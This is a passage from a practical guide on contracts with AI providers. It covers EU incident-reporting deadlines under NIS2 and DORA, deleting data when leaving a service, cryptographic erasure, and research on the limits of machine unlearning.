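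### Reporting deadlines after an incident

Two sets of EU rules impose short reporting deadlines on many customers. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that member states put into national law, mostly covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud providers. Financial firms follow DORA's reporting rules instead.

| Report | NIS2, for a significant incident | DORA, for a major incident |
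|---|---|---|
| Initial | 24 hours after becoming aware | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Follow-up | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after the initial report |
| Final | One month after the follow-up | One month after the latest follow-up |

If a financial firm recognises an incident as major only after the first 24 hours, it has four hours from then to report it to the authorities. The GDPR's separate 72-hour deadline may also apply.

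The customer's reporting deadline normally runs from when the customer learns of the incident, so a provider's late warning doesn't by itself cause a missed deadline. Getting the facts in time is harder, because to classify an incident under DORA, a bank has to estimate how many clients it affects, how long it has lasted, and whether data was lost.

Suppose the provider discovers an intrusion at 8:00 on Monday and warns the bank 24 hours later. If the incident is major, the bank's initial report is due by 8:00 on Wednesday. If the bank needs eight hours to classify the incident and four to write and approve the report, it needs the facts by 20:00 on Tuesday. After the first warning within 24 hours, the contract should therefore set further deadlines:

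- Within another 12 hours, the affected products, types of data, keys and dates, as far as the provider knows them.
- Daily updates until the incident is over.
- An explanation of the cause within four weeks, so that the bank can finish its final report.

If Fireworks had informed a bank at the same pace as it informed Notion, the bank would have had to file its initial report without knowing whether customer data was involved.

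An incident can happen without an attacker. Under DORA, one criterion for a major incident is that it lasts more than 24 hours, and the Opus 4.1 degradation lasted more than 48. A bank that used the model for a critical function would have had to check the other criteria too.

### What to delete at the end

Retiring a model doesn't by itself delete its weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models, and it retired Claude Opus 3 under this policy in January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Preservation helps researchers, but a customer that let a provider train on its data can't treat the model's retirement as deletion of that data.

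A customer that leaves a service should get a deletion date for each of these items:

| Item | Copies that are easy to miss | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Cleaned and tokenised versions, rejected rows | Provider, customer |
| Fine-tuned weights | Checkpoints, adapters stored on nodes | Provider, any second host |
| Caches | Stored prompts, temporary files | Provider, gateway operator |
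| Embeddings | Old versions of a search index | Whoever runs the index |
| Logs | Error reports, requests flagged by filters | Every firm in the chain |
| Backups | Copies in another region | Provider and its cloud company |
| Keys | API keys, storage roles, encryption keys | Both sides |

Embeddings can reveal the text they were made from, but people tend to forget them because they look like meaningless numbers. In 2023, Morris and colleagues reconstructed 92% of short texts exactly from their embeddings. A search index built from support conversations therefore needs the same protection as the conversations.

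The customer should first copy out what it needs, including the evaluation set and any logs that the law or an investigation requires. It then revokes the provider's access and its own API keys, so that no program creates new copies. Deletion comes next, and the encryption keys are destroyed last.

### Deleting data by destroying its key

Removing one customer's files from every backup can take months. If the provider encrypted those files with a key used for nothing else, destroying the key makes all the encrypted copies unreadable at once. NIST's guidance on erasing storage media, SP 800-88, recognises this method as cryptographic erasure.

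Erasing data by destroying its encryption key works only if the provider encrypted the data from the first write and destroys every copy of the key, including any in the key store's own backups. The provider can't use a single key for all customers, because destroying it would erase everyone's data. A key for each customer works when that customer leaves, but deleting one dataset earlier requires a key for each dataset. Key services often impose a waiting period to protect against mistakes (7 to 30 days at Amazon), so the data isn't erased as soon as the customer requests deletion.

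Destroying the key also leaves unencrypted copies in logs and caches readable, and it doesn't affect models trained on the data. A fine-tuned model is a separate file, usually encrypted with a different key, and continues to work after its training data becomes unreadable.

### Why the model still reflects deleted data

Each training example slightly changes many of a model's weights, and later examples change the same weights again. Nobody can therefore remove a conversation from the training data's effect on the model by deleting part of the model file. Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data.

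Retraining a model without the data removes that data's influence exactly. In 2021, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a version that needs less computation. The provider splits the dataset into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers. To remove one record, it retrains only the model trained on that record. The drawbacks are that each model is trained on less data and every request has to run through several models.

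Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead, for example by training it to stop giving the unwanted answers. They are much faster, but the information often remains in the weights. Deeb and Roger tested this in 2024 by fine-tuning unlearned models on some of the removed facts. The models recovered 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning on other removed facts that were not in the fine-tuning data. A hosted fine-tuning service could give a customer the access needed for this attack.

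The provider may even undo the unlearning by accident if it quantizes the model, a common way to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their other abilities kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Quantizing the models to four bits raised that figure to 83%. Anyone who tests an unlearned model should therefore test the exact version that customers will use.

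Later work is more encouraging, but the method takes a lot of computing. In 2025, Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a partly reset copy of a model to imitate the unlearned one, which passed on the desired behaviour but less of the hidden knowledge. At best, this resisted recovery of that knowledge as well as full retraining did, using 60% to 80% of the compute. That saving matters for a model that took months to train, but an adapter trained on ten thousand conversations is quick to retrain, so there is little reason to use an approximate method for it.

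A customer can retrain a fine-tuned model only while the provider still offers training on its base model. Under AWS's rules, customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs once a model's notice period begins, though they can continue to use models they have already fine-tuned. From 6 January 2027, even active OpenAI customers can't create fine-tuning jobs, but their fine-tuned models keep running until the base model is shut down. If someone asks for their conversation to be removed after training closes, the customer may have to retire the whole fine-tuned model early. The customer should therefore deal with outstanding deletion requests and do any final retraining before then.
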